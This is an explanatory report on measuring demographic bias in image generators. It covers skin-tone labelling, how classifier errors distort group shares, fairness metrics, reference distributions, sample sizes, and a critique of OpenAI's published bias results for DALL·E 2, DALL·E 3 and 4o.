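Skin-tone scales avoid some of the problems with racial categories and capture differences within them. A generator could show many Black people, all of them light-skinned. This matters because of colourism, the tendency to treat people with darker skin worse, including within a racial group. *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People* (2026), an audit of image models from Google and OpenAI, measures both skin tone and gender.

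Dermatologists developed the six-type Fitzpatrick scale to predict how skin reacts to ultraviolet light, and it distinguishes light tones better than dark ones. Many researchers now prefer the newer Monk Skin Tone scale, which has ten tones, from 1 (lightest) to 10 (darkest). Ellis Monk of Harvard designed it to cover a wider range without giving annotators too many choices.

People using a ten-tone scale often choose different tones for the same person. In *Skin Tone in the Wild* (Matias, Lobo and colleagues, 2026), annotators independently labelled 1,000 people from existing photo collections. Pairs of annotators agreed exactly 38.8% of the time and were within one step of each other 88% of the time. Lighting makes the task harder. Matias and colleagues note that someone with tone 10 can look like tone 3 under intense light.

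Skin tone labels also vary with the annotator's location. For *Consensus and Subjectivity of Skin Tone Annotation for ML Fairness*, Schumann, Olanubi and colleagues (2023) photographed 19 people under varied lighting, and Monk approved the reference labels. In some images, professional photographers in India tended to choose tones 3 to 5, while those in the US chose 5 to 7. Trained annotators from India, the Philippines, Brazil, Hungary and Ghana also differed by region, but the median of their answers was within one step of Monk's label for all but one of the people photographed. For difficult images, Schumann and colleagues recommend ten ratings, two from each of five regions, instead of the usual three.

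Task design also has an effect. *Skin Deep* (2023) reports that the order in which annotators see the skin tones can change how certain they feel about their choice.

The simplest automatic method finds the skin pixels, averages their colour and picks the nearest of the ten tones on the Monk scale. According to *INFELM* (Jin, Liu and colleagues, 2025), this fails because the tones are unevenly spaced as colours, and so much of the colour range lies closest to tones 5 and 6 that many different faces get one of those two labels. Lighting and artistic style also change the pixel colours. On synthetic faces, this method had a precision of 36%, even when a label one step off counted as correct. The paper's own classifier reached 90%.

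Some of that advantage comes from training on other images in the same collection. The classifier also uses face-shape features, which it learned from pictures generated for six ethnic groups. These features may compensate for bad lighting, but they could also cause the classifier to miss a bias that skin-tone scales are meant to catch. If a generator gives an African-looking woman unrealistically light skin, the classifier may still label her skin as dark, partly because of the shape of her face. Matias and colleagues told their annotators not to infer skin tone from race.

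### Can a vision-language model judge skin tone?

*Colorism in Multimodal AI* (Maurya, Shukla and Panat, 2026) compared skin-tone labels from three vision-language models with labels from 60 people, using the photographs that Schumann and colleagues released. The table gives the average distance from the reference label and how often the labeller chose the right broad group (tones 1–3, 4–6 or 7–10).

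| Labeller | Average error, in steps | Right broad group |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 0.93 | 81% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite | 0.98 | 79% |
| GPT-4o mini | 1.35 | 71% |
| Best person | 1.20 | 72% |
| Average person | 1.46 | 59% |
| Worst person | 1.60 | 52% |

GPT-5 mini did better than every person on both measures, though the best person chose exactly the right tone slightly more often (37% against 35%). GPT-4o mini gave no usable answer for about a quarter of the images, which would be a problem if it declined more often for some groups.

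The human baseline is weak, however, because the participants were volunteers who scanned a QR code in university buildings in Munich, and only 60 of about 210 finished the survey. The trained annotators in the earlier study did much better as a group, with a median that was on average 0.78 steps from the reference label. A good vision-language model seems to beat a typical volunteer, but not a trained panel.

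Maurya and colleagues then used GPT-5 mini to label 2,515 generated portraits. The prompts covered 210 occupations and, for each one, asked for a person from a "high income family" and a person from a "low income family". Skin tones 1 to 5 made up 96% of the high-income portraits and 69% of the low-income ones. On average, skin in the low-income portraits was darker by 1.6 steps with GPT-5 Image mini, 1.5 with Gemini 2.5 Flash Image and 0.8 with Grok 2 Image.

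The gap for Grok is smaller than the labeller's average error of 0.93 steps, but that doesn't invalidate it, because random errors mostly cancel out over hundreds of images. A systematic error would remain, for example if generators showed poorer people in dimmer light and the labeller mistook that for darker skin. Requesting a plain background and a neutral expression narrowed the gaps only a little, to 1.5, 1.4 and 0.6 steps, which makes differences in setting a less likely explanation. But Maurya and colleagues checked GPT-5 mini only on real photographs, and they acknowledge that peculiarities of generated images may account for some of the effect.

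### How a 97% accurate classifier gets the share wrong

Researchers long assumed that an accurate classifier would accurately measure each group's share of the generated images. Teo, Abdollahzadeh and Cheung (2023) tested this against hand labels in *On Measuring Fairness in Generative Models*. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk labelled about 9,000 faces from each of two generators, StyleGAN2 and StyleSwin, and about 2,000 from Stable Diffusion. Teo and colleagues treated these labels as the truth and ran classifiers on the same images, in 30 batches of 400.

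Hand labelling showed that 64.2% of StyleGAN2's faces were women. The best classifier, which was about 97% accurate, gave 61.0%, an error of 3.2 percentage points and a relative error of 4.98%. A classifier with 86% accuracy gave 53.2%, which makes a clearly skewed generator look almost balanced.

The reason is simple arithmetic. Let $p$ be the true share of women, $a$ the chance that the labeller gets a woman right, and $b$ the chance that it gets a man right. The observed share $q$ consists of the women it labels correctly plus the men it mistakes for women:

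$$q = p\,a + (1-p)(1-b)$$

For the best classifier, $a$ was 0.947 and $b$ was 0.983. It missed 5.3% of the women and mistook only 1.7% of the men for women, and there were more women to miss. Anyone who knows $a$ and $b$ can solve the equation for the true share:

$$p = \frac{q - (1-b)}{a + b - 1}$$

For StyleGAN2, the correction gives (0.610 − 0.017) / 0.930, or 63.8%, which reduces the relative error from 4.98% to 0.62%. With the 86% accurate classifier, the correction reduces the error from 17.13% to 0.93%.

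An even more accurate labeller, CLIP, had the same problem with Stable Diffusion. It was right about 98.7% of the time, but for the prompt "A photo with the face of an individual" it put the share of women at 20.3% instead of 18.6%, a relative error of 9.14%. Most of the people were men, so mislabelling even a few of them as women raised the women's share. The correction reduced the error to 0.05%.

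In both cases the errors moved the result towards 50%, so the generator looked fairer than it was. If $a$ and $b$ are both 0.9, a generator that never draws a woman appears to draw women in 10% of its images.

The correction also works for more than two groups, but the tester then has to invert a table showing how often members of each group receive each label. The correction becomes unreliable when two groups receive similar mixes of labels, so it helps little with Latino and Middle Eastern faces.

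### What labelling errors do to a before-and-after comparison

Teo and colleagues used their result to question earlier claims of progress. One debiasing method was reported to improve fairness by 2.35%, and two later methods, the second of which was their own, by a further 0.75% and 0.32%. All three gains are smaller than the 4.98% error they found with the same type of classifier.

This is a good reason for caution, but it doesn't show that the gains were unreal. If the labeller is equally accurate on both versions, much of the error affects both results and cancels when the tester subtracts one from the other. What remains is

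$$q_2 - q_1 = (a + b - 1)(p_2 - p_1)$$

When $a$ and $b$ are both 0.9, the measured change is 80% of the true change. If a fix raises the share of women from 20% to 40%, the measured share rises from 26% to 42%, which is 16 points instead of 20. A labeller whose error rates stay constant will therefore understate the effect of a fix, but will find an effect where nothing changed only by chance.

That protection disappears if the labeller's accuracy changes along with the generator. Suppose the true share of women stays at 30% and the labeller recognises 95% of men in both versions' images. It recognises 95% of women in the old version's images but only 85% in the new version's, because the new style is less familiar.

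- Old version: 0.30 × 0.95 + 0.70 × 0.05 = 32%
- New version: 0.30 × 0.85 + 0.70 × 0.05 = 29%

The observed share falls by three points although nothing about the people changed. The same shift could hide a real improvement. If a fix had raised the true share to 33%, the observed share would be 31.4%, still below the old result. Applying the correction with the old accuracy turns the new version's 29% into 26.7%, which is further from the true 30%.

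A classifier's accuracy can change from one collection of images to another. Matias and colleagues trained a skin-tone classifier that came within one step of the human label for 87% of test images from their own collection, but for only 70% of images from another collection of photographs. Teo and colleagues found that accuracy on real photographs was a good guide to accuracy on their generated faces. But their generators, StyleGAN2 and StyleSwin, were trained on celebrity portraits and produced similar ones, so the result may not carry over to a product that also makes cartoons and watercolours.

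A change of prompt may be enough to change how often a classifier mislabels faces. In checks by Wei and colleagues, FairFace labelled 70% of the faces as white when the prompt specified a happy white person, and 80% when it specified a disgusted one. They take their checks as evidence that FairFace doesn't inflate the white share under negative emotions, but these two figures suggest a little inflation. If half the people in each set were white, the difference would add about five points to the white share for "disgusted". That is far too small to explain all of the 32-point rise they reported, but it is larger than the effect of many fixes.

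A tester therefore has to check the labeller on images from both versions of the generator. The images should come from the under-specified prompts used in the test, since prompts that name a group may produce faces that are easier to label. If people label a random sample with the two versions mixed together, they can't favour the new one. The tester can then calculate $a$ and $b$ for each version and use them to correct that version's share.

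The sample's size limits how small a change the test can detect. With a sample of 100 women and an accuracy of about 95%, the tester knows $a$ to within roughly four points. For a true share of 30%, this error alone leaves an uncertainty of about 1.4 points in the corrected result. That is precise enough to confirm a rise from 30% to 45%, but not one from 30% to 31%.

The check also requires images from the old version. Once the developer retires that version, only testers who saved images from it can check whether the labeller treated both versions' images alike.

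## Turning labelled images into a score

Once every image has a label, the tester has counts for each prompt, such as 17 men and 3 women for "a doctor". To reduce hundreds of these counts to one or two numbers, the tester has to decide what to average and what to compare the result with. Either decision can change whether a fix appears to have worked.

### Group shares

The simplest score is the share of images that show each group. If $N_g$ of $N$ images show group $g$, then

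$$p_g = \frac{N_g}{N}$$

The main difficulty is deciding which images to count in $N$. For *Do Existing Testing Tools Really Uncover Gender Bias in Text-to-Image Models?* (2025), annotators labelled 6,000 images from three models. On average, 64% showed men, 24% showed women and 12% were unusable, for instance because of a blurred face or several people. Leaving out the unusable images raises men's share to 72% and women's to 28%. So if a new version only drew clearer faces, women's share of all images could rise by about four points with no change in who appeared.

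Masks can have a similar effect. In *T2I-BiasBench*, Jaiswal, Arjaria and colleagues (2026) used the prompt "A doctor performing surgery in a hospital". Surgical masks and gowns hid the doctor's gender in 42% of the images from Stable Diffusion 1.5. The model got a bias score of 0.06 on a scale from 0 to 1, the lowest for any model and prompt in the study. Jaiswal and colleagues acknowledge that the masks artificially lowered the score.

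The score also leaves out refused requests. When Dai and colleagues ran their neutral prompts on Google's Nano Banana 2, it returned no image for 21.2% of requests, mostly ones involving race, religion or profession. A developer could improve a product's score by making the product refuse the prompts it handles worst.

### Entropy and mixed prompts

Entropy measures how evenly the images spread over $k$ groups:

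$$h = -\frac{1}{\log k}\sum_{g=1}^{k} p_g \log p_g$$

Dividing by $\log k$ keeps the result between 0 (one group only) and 1 (equal shares), however many groups there are. For two groups, an 80–20 split has an entropy of 0.72 and a 90–10 split has 0.47.

A simpler alternative to entropy is the parity difference, the gap between two groups' shares. It rises by 0.2 when an 80–20 split becomes 90–10, and by another 0.2 when that becomes 100–0. Entropy falls by 0.25 in the first step and 0.47 in the second. *HoloFair* (Chen, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) uses entropy because it penalises the disappearance of a group especially heavily. But entropy is also very sensitive to labelling errors when almost all the images show one group. If a generator draws only men and the labeller mistakes 2% of them for women, the entropy over a large set of images is 0.14 instead of 0.

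A third score is the frequency of mixed outputs, meaning the proportion of prompts that produce more than one group over repeated attempts. If a prompt produces men with probability $p$, the chance that $n$ images include both men and women is

$$1 - p^n - (1-p)^n$$

A prompt that yields 95% men still counts as mixed in 64% of 20-image runs (author's calculation). The score therefore detects prompts that always produce the same group well, but it barely distinguishes a strong skew from an even split. It also depends on the number of images per prompt. With five images, the same prompt would count as mixed only 23% of the time.

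The score in *A Unified Debiasing Approach for Vision-Language Models across Modalities and Tasks* (2024) also depends on the number of images. It is the share of the more common gender among ten images of a profession, averaged over professions. A balanced generator would score about 62%, because ten images split exactly five–five only about a quarter of the time. With 100 images per profession, it would score about 54% (author's calculations). A tester who generated more images for the new version than for the old one would therefore see the score improve even if the generator's bias hadn't changed.

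### Distance from a reference distribution

To compare images with a standard other than equal shares, a tester needs a reference distribution $q$ and a measure of distance from it. Nizam and Davis (2026), in *Who Defines Fairness?*, add up the squared differences:

$$E = \sum_{i=1}^{k} (p_i - q_i)^2$$

Another common choice is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which Jaiswal and colleagues use with equal shares as the reference:

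$$D(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_{i=1}^{k} p_i \log_2 \frac{p_i}{q_i}$$

When every $q_i$ is $1/k$, this equals $(1-h)\log_2 k$, so higher entropy means a smaller distance from equal shares. A developer who reports entropy and wants it to rise has therefore chosen equal shares as the reference distribution, even without saying so in the report.

Most distance measures don't show which group is overrepresented. A set with 70% women and a set with 30% women are both 0.08 from an even split on the squared measure. In Jaiswal and colleagues' test, Gemini 2.5 Flash drew all 15 surgeons as women and got the worst possible bias score, 1.00. The researchers recommend adding a sign to the score to show which group dominates. Fifteen images are enough to rule out an even split, but a generator that drew 18% men would produce 15 women in a row about one time in 20.

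A score's name can also mislead. Jaiswal and colleagues calculate "bias amplification" by adding up each group's distance from an equal share, and they interpret values above 1 as proof that a model exaggerates its training data. The formula doesn't use the training data, so it can't show that. They also report 0.00 for Gemini's surgeons, who were 100% women, although the formula gives 1 for that result when there are two groups.

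### Which reference?

Published tests use equal shares more often than any other reference. The catalogue by Luna and colleagues has 28 entries based on perceived gender. Of these, 13 compare the shares of women and men with each other or with an even split, four use real-world proportions, and two use a target the tester chooses. The rest use other measures, such as whether the gender matches a stereotype.

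Equal shares are easy to apply, and they don't reproduce a profession's history of exclusion in new pictures of it. But they don't account for how common each group is, and the result depends on how the tester draws the categories. If a test has four groups, splitting "Asian" into three groups raises the required share of Asian people from 25% to 50%.

Workforce statistics avoid some of that arbitrariness, and generators usually don't match them either. Smith and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Naik and Nushi in which only 8 of 43 occupations came within 5% of the US figures. But a generator could pass this test by reproducing an inequality. The test also ties a product used worldwide to one country's labour market, and workforce statistics don't cover prompts like "a happy person". Nizam and Davis use worldwide statistics by default where these exist. This removes the national slant, but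 the world average may be of little use to a Kenyan teacher who wants pictures of a typical classroom.

Nizam and Davis's example shows how much the choice matters. They have a language model look up a profession's demographics, and for "doctor" it returned 55.2% white, 19.7% Asian, 5.8% Black and 19.3% other. These figures can stand in for workforce statistics, though they aren't official. Suppose a generator matched them exactly over thousands of images, and the test allowed each group's share to be up to five percentage points off target.

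| Reference | Largest gap | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The workforce figures above | None | Pass |
| Equal shares of the four groups | White people, 30 points too many | Fail |
| World population, about 60% of which lives in Asia | Asian people, roughly 40 points too few | Fail |
| No target | Undefined | No verdict |

Some researchers do not choose which distribution counts as fair. *FairGen* (2025) presents a method for steering a generator towards any distribution and treats the definition of a fair one as out of scope. Nizam and Davis let the user pick equal shares, national or global statistics, or a custom target, and then measure how closely the images match it. They concede that the target may itself be biased.

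A declared target is still very useful for verifying a fix, because it turns "less biased" into a claim that a test can refute. This only works if the developer declares the target before seeing the results. Otherwise, the developer in the table could test all three references and publish only the first row.

The target and the labels also have to use the same categories. Labour statistics are broken down by race or ethnicity, while Nizam and Davis label skin tone. When a target comes from such statistics, Nizam and Davis can report whether skin tones shifted in the expected direction, but they can't calculate the distance from the target.

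OpenAI's position is closest to having no target. In its 2025 addendum on 4o image generation, OpenAI wrote that its data "doesn't suggest there's a single 'correct' or ideal balance". But it also named higher entropy as a key measure of progress, which in practice makes equal shares the goal. Its stated long-term aim of adapting images to the user's location could conflict with this measure, because a generator that adapted successfully would have low entropy in a country where nearly everyone belongs to one ethnic group. OpenAI wants an entropy of 0 for prompts such as "The founding fathers", which it tests separately.

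Smith and colleagues complain that researchers rarely defend the targets they use. They argue that neither equal shares nor real-world proportions are fair by definition, and that a generator can reach 50–50 while still serving one group worse. They also cite a 2025 paper by Richter, Krügel and Uhl (two of whom co-wrote the survey) that reports users would rather AI depict what is real than what is ideal. This is a reason to take workforce statistics seriously, but it doesn't show that they are the right target, since the people a generator leaves out may not be its users.

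Testers who agree on a reference still need a pass mark. For any claim that a generator *is* fair, Smith and colleagues want a tolerance fixed in advance and a calculation of the uncertainty. The tolerance has to be set with that uncertainty in mind. If the target is 50% women, give or take five points, and the tester makes 100 images, a generator exactly on target would fail about 27% of the time by chance (author's calculation).

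### What pooling hides

Pooling can hide an association, as the earlier example of rich and poor people showed. If a generator draws every doctor as a man and every nurse as a woman, a pool with equal numbers of doctors and nurses has an even gender split and an entropy of 1. *A Unified Debiasing Approach for Vision-Language Models across Modalities and Tasks* criticises an earlier measure that would rate such a generator as unbiased.

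Pooling can also make a fix that strengthens a stereotype look successful. If a generator draws no women engineers, and a fix raises women's share of nurses from 60% to 100%, their share of a pool with equal numbers of engineers and nurses rises from 30% to an even 50%.

The obvious remedy is to calculate the entropy for each prompt and then take the average, but this hides something else. The stereotyped generator has an average entropy of 0, and so does one that never draws women at all. To tell them apart, a tester can subtract the average entropy from the pooled entropy:

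$$I = h(\bar{p}) - \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m} h(p_j)$$

Here $m$ is the number of prompts, $p_j$ is the distribution for prompt $j$, and $\bar{p}$ is the distribution when all prompts have equal weight. With two groups, $I$ is the mutual information between gender and prompt, in bits. It measures how much knowing the prompt helps to guess the gender.

| Generator | Pooled entropy | Average entropy per prompt | Dependence on the prompt, $I$ |
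|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors and nurses all men | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Doctors all men, nurses all women | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Doctors and nurses both half women | 1 | 1 | 0 |

No single column identifies all three generators, so a tester needs at least two.

Averaging over prompts can also hide very bad scores on a few of them. Chen and colleagues tested eight models with 300 neutral prompts and 450 that mentioned a trait, such as "aggressive", "poor" or "professional", and calculated entropy for gender, age and race. On neutral prompts SDXL scored 0.82, the best. On the trait prompts it averaged 0.43, and its score at the tenth percentile (only a tenth of results fall below this) was 0.29, the second-worst. FLUX.1-dev scored 0.69 on neutral prompts and 0.67 at the tenth percentile. When Chen and colleagues combined the two scores, FLUX.1-dev came first and SDXL seventh.

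The combined score is the cube root of the product of the entropies for gender, race and age, which limits how far good results on gender and age can make up for a bad one on race. Entropies of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1 have an ordinary average of 0.63 but a combined score of 0.43. The score still treats each attribute separately. A generator that drew half young women and half elderly men would look balanced on gender and get credit for including both ages, although it never drew an elderly woman.

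### OpenAI's comparison of DALL·E 3 and 4o

OpenAI published the addendum on 25 March 2025, with the launch of 4o image generation, the successor to DALL·E 3. It contains unusually detailed demographic results for both systems. These are the shares it reported for prompts about individuals and about groups, with 20 samples per prompt:

| Share of people shown | Individuals, DALL·E 3 | Individuals, 4o | Groups, DALL·E 3 | Groups, 4o |
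|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 86% | 79% | 61% | 56% |
| Women | 14% | 21% | 35% | 44% |
| White | 90% | 67% | 81% | 64% |
| Black | 0% | 19% | 3% | 21% |
| East Asian | 7% | 2% | 13% | 4% |
| Indian | 0% | 2% | 0% | 3% |
| Latino | 1% | 5% | 2% | 6% |
| Middle Eastern | 2% | 5% | 1% | 1% |
| Southeast Asian | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Light skin | 90% | 59% | 88% | 62% |
| Medium skin | 10% | 29% | 9% | 24% |
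| Dark skin | 0% | 12% | 3% | 15% |
| Very dark skin | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

DALL·E 3's gender shares for groups add up to only 96%, although a footnote says that OpenAI scaled all the numbers to total 100%.

OpenAI considered entropy and the frequency of mixed outputs more useful scores than the shares. The addendum calls entropy "skew", even though a higher value means less skew.

| Prompts and attribute | Entropy, DALL·E 3 | Entropy, 4o | Mixed prompts, DALL·E 3 | Mixed prompts, 4o |
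|---|---|---|---|---|
| Individuals, gender | 0.17 | 0.27 | 35% | 46% |
| Individuals, race | 0.13 | 0.36 | 52% | 85% |
| Individuals, skin tone | 0.18 | 0.50 | 61% | 96% |
| Groups, gender | 0.82 | 0.95 | 95% | 100% |
| Groups, race | 0.27 | 0.50 | 80% | 100% |
| Groups, skin tone | 0.26 | 0.61 | 89% | 100% |

4o did better in all twelve comparisons, and OpenAI concluded that it "exhibits less bias than DALL·E 3" across all its metrics. OpenAI also acknowledged that 4o's images still favoured men and light-skinned people.

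The East Asian share fell from 7% to 2% of individuals and from 13% to 4% of people in groups. The summary scores still rose, because the white share fell sharply and the Black share grew. Anyone checking whether a fix had helped East Asian users would need the shares in the first table.

The weakest result is gender in images of individuals. With 4o, 54% of prompts produced the same gender in all 20 images. Men made up 79% of the images overall. If every prompt had produced men at that rate, about 99% of prompts would have produced both genders, instead of 46% (author's calculation). The share of men must therefore have varied widely between prompts.

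The entropies give a rough estimate of how much gender depended on the prompt. Pooling all the images of individuals gives a gender entropy of about 0.58 for DALL·E 3 and 0.74 for 4o (author's calculation from the shares). OpenAI's published figures of 0.17 and 0.27 are far lower, so they are probably averages over prompts, but the addendum doesn't give the averaging method. If they weight each prompt equally, the dependence of gender on the prompt was 0.58 − 0.17 = 0.41 bits for DALL·E 3 and 0.74 − 0.27 = 0.47 bits for 4o, so it did not fall even though the overall shares became more even.

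On that reading, 4o drew more women overall, but the prompt still largely determined which gender appeared. The same numbers look more favourable when dependence on the prompt is expressed as a share of the pooled entropy, because that share fell slightly, from 71% in DALL·E 3 to 64% in 4o. For groups, the improvement is clear on either measure. After scaling DALL·E 3's shares to 100%, the dependence falls from about 0.13 to 0.04 bits.

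### How many images are enough?

The fall in the male share of individuals, from 86% to 79%, could also be partly chance. The number of images a tester needs from each version to detect a change from $p_1$ to $p_2$ is roughly

$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,[p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)]}{(p_1 - p_2)^2}$$

The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5%, and the 0.84 gives the test an 80% chance of detecting a real change of that size. Telling 86% from 79% takes about 460 independent images per model (author's calculation). Detecting the fall in the white share from 90% to 67% takes only about 46.

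Images from the same prompt aren't independent evidence about prompts in general. If "a plumber" produces 20 men, the last 19 add little to what the first one showed. With $m$ images per prompt, the tester has to multiply the required number by

$$1 + (m-1)\rho$$

where $\rho$ runs from 0, if the prompt makes no difference, to 1, if it completely determines the result. With 20 images per prompt and a $\rho$ of 0.5, the 460 images become about 4,800, spread over some 240 prompts. For a fixed budget, more prompts with fewer images each are usually better than the reverse.

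A test needs less data if it runs the same prompts on both versions, because this cancels much of the variation between prompts. It also needs less if the developer claims an improvement only on the exact prompts tested, because differences between prompts then add no uncertainty, though few customers would care about such a narrow claim.

A few images per prompt can be enough to estimate an average over many prompts, but they are a poor guide to any single prompt. Dai and colleagues selected scenes for their benchmark because Qwen-Image leaned towards the stereotype in three sample images. When they generated three new images for each of 300 selected scenes, only 61.2% still leaned that way. Chance probably explains much of the drop, but the selection rule was also lenient, since a scene qualified if either of two judging models detected a lean.

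A developer who picks the worst prompts from a small test, changes the product and retests only those prompts will usually see an improvement even if the change did nothing, because some of the prompts were on the list only because of an unlucky first sample.

Dai and colleagues calculate their margins of error by bootstrapping over scenes. They draw scenes at random from the benchmark, with repeats allowed, and keep all the images from a scene together. Repeating this many times shows how much the score would vary with a different selection of scenes.

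OpenAI's addendum gives neither margins of error nor the number of prompts, so a reader can't tell whether the seven-point fall in the male share is due to chance. Chance is less likely to explain the larger changes in race and skin tone, unless the test used very few prompts.

OpenAI has since published significance tests for other image results. For ChatGPT Images 2.5, it compared how often the new and old versions produced or blocked unsafe images, using a test for paired results that counts only the cases where the two versions differ. The same method would suit a bias test that classified each prompt's outputs as mixed or not. But neither the document reporting this comparison nor OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026) contains demographic results.

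## Developers' own before-and-after tests

A developer can compare a system with and without a fix, as OpenAI did with its two GLIDE models, and can keep the old version after the public loses access to it. Its own before-and-after test could therefore be the best evidence that a fix worked, if it publishes enough for others to judge the test.

The cases below all come from OpenAI, which has published claims and test results for its image products since 2022. They don't show what Google, Midjourney, Black Forest Labs or xAI test or publish.

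### What a sound comparison needs

Both versions have to receive the same prompts, with the same number of images for each, and run with the same settings, which are easy to overlook. For its ChatGPT Images 2.0 card, OpenAI designed 3,112 prompts to provoke images that break its content rules, then ran them in the product's standard and thinking modes. Before any filtering, 22.0% of the images broke the rules in standard mode, compared with 6.7% in thinking mode. Someone who tested an old version in standard mode and a new one in thinking mode could report that drop as progress. A bias test also has to hold constant the language, any earlier conversation and, unless it is the fix being tested, prompt rewriting.

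The same labeller has to judge both sets of images without knowing which version made each one, and the tester has to check the labeller's accuracy on each set.

The tester should also choose the main measure before seeing any results, because reasonable measures can lead to different conclusions. In the Images 2.0 test, the share of all outputs that ended up safe was almost the same in standard mode (99.1%) and thinking mode (99.2%), but the safety filters caught 96.1% of the rule-breaking images in standard mode and only 87.5% in thinking mode. The overall shares were close because thinking mode made fewer rule-breaking images to begin with. The Images 2.0 card calls the share caught "the relevant end-to-end production safety metric", although what users see depends on the share of all outputs that break the rules and get through.

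Bias tests give developers even more scores to choose from. OpenAI used twelve summary scores to compare DALL·E 3 with 4o. If a tester calculates twelve independent scores for two versions that don't differ at all, there is a 46% chance that at least one will show a "significant" difference at the 5% level (author's calculation).

Developers who publish a result should include a margin of error for the change itself and enough detail for someone else to repeat the test: the version names and dates, the prompts, the number of images, the instructions to the labellers and the raw counts. They can publish some of the prompts and hold back the rest.

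Before-and-after tests can show that one version is less biased than another. To credit a particular fix, the developer also has to compare the same system with and without it, because a new release usually changes the model, the filters and the prompt rewriting together. Customers may not care which change helped, but a developer who plans to reuse the fix should.

### DALL·E 2 and the factor of 12

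In July 2022, OpenAI announced a technique to make DALL·E 2's images of people "more accurately reflect the diversity of the world's population" when a prompt was under-specified, such as "firefighter". OpenAI gave one sentence of evidence, reporting that users in an internal evaluation were 12 times more likely to say that the images included people of diverse backgrounds after the change.

OpenAI didn't publish the prompts, the number of users or images, the wording of the question, or a margin of error. It also didn't report whether users knew which images came from the new version.

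The most serious omission is the baseline, which is how often users called the images diverse before the fix. If "12 times more likely" compares two percentages, the baseline was at most 8.3%, since twelve times anything higher would exceed 100%. The claim fits a rise from 1% to 12% or from 8% to 96%, so the fix could usually fail or almost always work. If OpenAI compared odds (the chance of a "yes" divided by the chance of a "no"), a rise from 50% to 92% would also fit.

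The measure also doesn't match the stated goal of reflecting the world's population. Users could say that a set of images "included people of diverse backgrounds" even if only one person in it looked different from the rest.

The choice of test cases may also have increased the measured improvement. OpenAI wrote that biased images flagged by early users had helped it to "inform and evaluate" the fix. If it retested the prompts behind those images, part of the improvement could have been chance, though chance alone could hardly produce a twelvefold change.

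Users soon figured out how the fix worked. New Scientist's *AI art tool DALL-E 2 adds 'black' or 'female' to some image prompts* (2022) reported that Richard Zhang of Adobe Research gave DALL·E 2 the unfinished prompt "a person holding a sign that says". It drew a Black woman holding a sign that read "BLACK". A similar prompt for a stick figure produced a man with the caption "BLACK MALE". The obvious explanation was that OpenAI's system had added those words to the end of the prompts, and the generator had drawn them as text. Jamie Simon of the University of California, Berkeley, told the magazine that generated images rarely contained coherent text unless it was in the prompt.

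An OpenAI spokesperson confirmed to New Scientist that the system added a race and gender to underspecified prompts, "with weights based on the world's population". The company refused to give the magazine access to run its own tests.

The sign trick was simple and clever, and it revealed the mechanism better than OpenAI's announcement had. It couldn't measure the effect, because a handful of signs is too few to estimate how often the system added words or how often the generator followed them. The Daily Beast's *Image Generators Like DALL-E Are Mimicking Our Worst Biases* reported that the change increased diversity for prompts about people but left the cause of the bias in place.

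The spokesperson's statement also gave testers a reference distribution, which the announcement lacked. If the added words followed the world's population and the images matched them, about half the people generated from an under-specified prompt should be women and about 60% should look Asian. *Social Biases through the Text-to-Image Generation Lens* (2023) found 70% men in DALL·E 2's images for "person". That counts against the fix only if the images came from a version with the fix switched on. Even then, it would show only that the product missed its target. Testers would need a matching figure from before the update to tell whether it had improved.

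*Easily Accessible Text-to-Image Generation Amplifies Demographic Stereotypes at Large Scale* (2022), also by outside researchers, gives examples of stereotypes that persisted in DALL·E's images despite OpenAI's safeguards. Prompts that named no country produced images most like those for North America, and adding "Africa" produced images that showed the continent mainly as a place of poverty. The researchers suggest that OpenAI had addressed occupational biases because computer scientists had studied them most, while subtler biases remained.

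The researchers found all their examples on the first page of results, without searching through hundreds of images. But they chose the prompts, so the examples show that stereotypes survived the fix, but not how common they were. The examples also don't contradict the factor of 12, because OpenAI's users could have seen far more varied firefighters in the same month that "Africa" returned pictures of poverty.

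### DALL·E 3 and a test of wording

OpenAI published scores for DALL·E 3, but they measured the wording of prompts rather than the people in the images. The demographic evaluation in the October 2023 system card checked whether ChatGPT, which rewrites users' prompts for DALL·E 3, added gender and race where needed, and which genders and races it added.

OpenAI tested two changes. One was to tune the standing instructions that tell ChatGPT how to rewrite prompts. The other was to have a second language model rewrite the result again. The test covered every combination:

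| Instructions to ChatGPT | No second rewrite | Second rewrite by GPT-4 | Second rewrite by a fine-tuned GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untuned | 60.8 | 71.6 | 71.1 |
| Tuned | 64.0 (released) | 75.3 | 77.1 |

This design separates the effects of the two changes well. Tuning the instructions added between 3.2 and 6.0 points, and a second rewrite added between 10.3 and 13.1. OpenAI released the version with tuned instructions and no second rewrite, which achieved about a fifth of the gain from making both changes. With a second rewrite, even the untuned instructions would have scored higher than the released version.

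OpenAI explained that it had weighed latency, performance and user experience. The trade-off is plausible because another model call makes every user wait longer, and OpenAI deserves credit for publishing the options it rejected. But anyone who quotes the 77.1 as evidence about DALL·E 3 is describing a version that users didn't get at launch.

The scores are hard to interpret beyond their order. Each combines accuracy on several tasks that represent OpenAI's "idealized behavior", and OpenAI warns in the card that the scores are meaningful only relative to each other, so a score of 64.0 doesn't mean that ChatGPT handled 64% of requests properly. The card includes neither the number of prompts nor a margin of error. If the score were a simple percentage of prompts handled correctly, reliably detecting a rise from 60.8% to 64.0% would take about 3,600 prompts per version, or fewer if the analysis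 compared the two versions' results on each prompt (author's calculation). The larger gains from a second rewrite are much less likely to be due to chance.

Scoring the wording is fast, takes few resources, and avoids most of the problems of labelling faces, because "a Black woman" in a prompt is unambiguous, while a generated face may not be. The fix also changed the wording, so scoring it directly tested the part that had changed.

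But the generator can still fail to follow a good prompt. *Social Biases through the Text-to-Image Generation Lens* found that when prompts asked DALL·E 2 for a man or a woman in a given job, 5% of the images showed the opposite gender. Prompts for a "black mail carrier" and a "black crane operator" returned white people. DALL·E 3 follows prompts more closely, so it probably failed less often, but the demographic score couldn't detect these failures. It also couldn't detect when one person's description changed how the generator drew someone else, as happened with the violinist and the guitarist.

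The card includes some before-and-after pictures. For the prompt "A portrait of a veterinarian", it shows one row of images from before OpenAI tuned the system's instructions and another from after. Such pictures illustrate the intended effect, but a developer can choose a prompt for which the fix worked.

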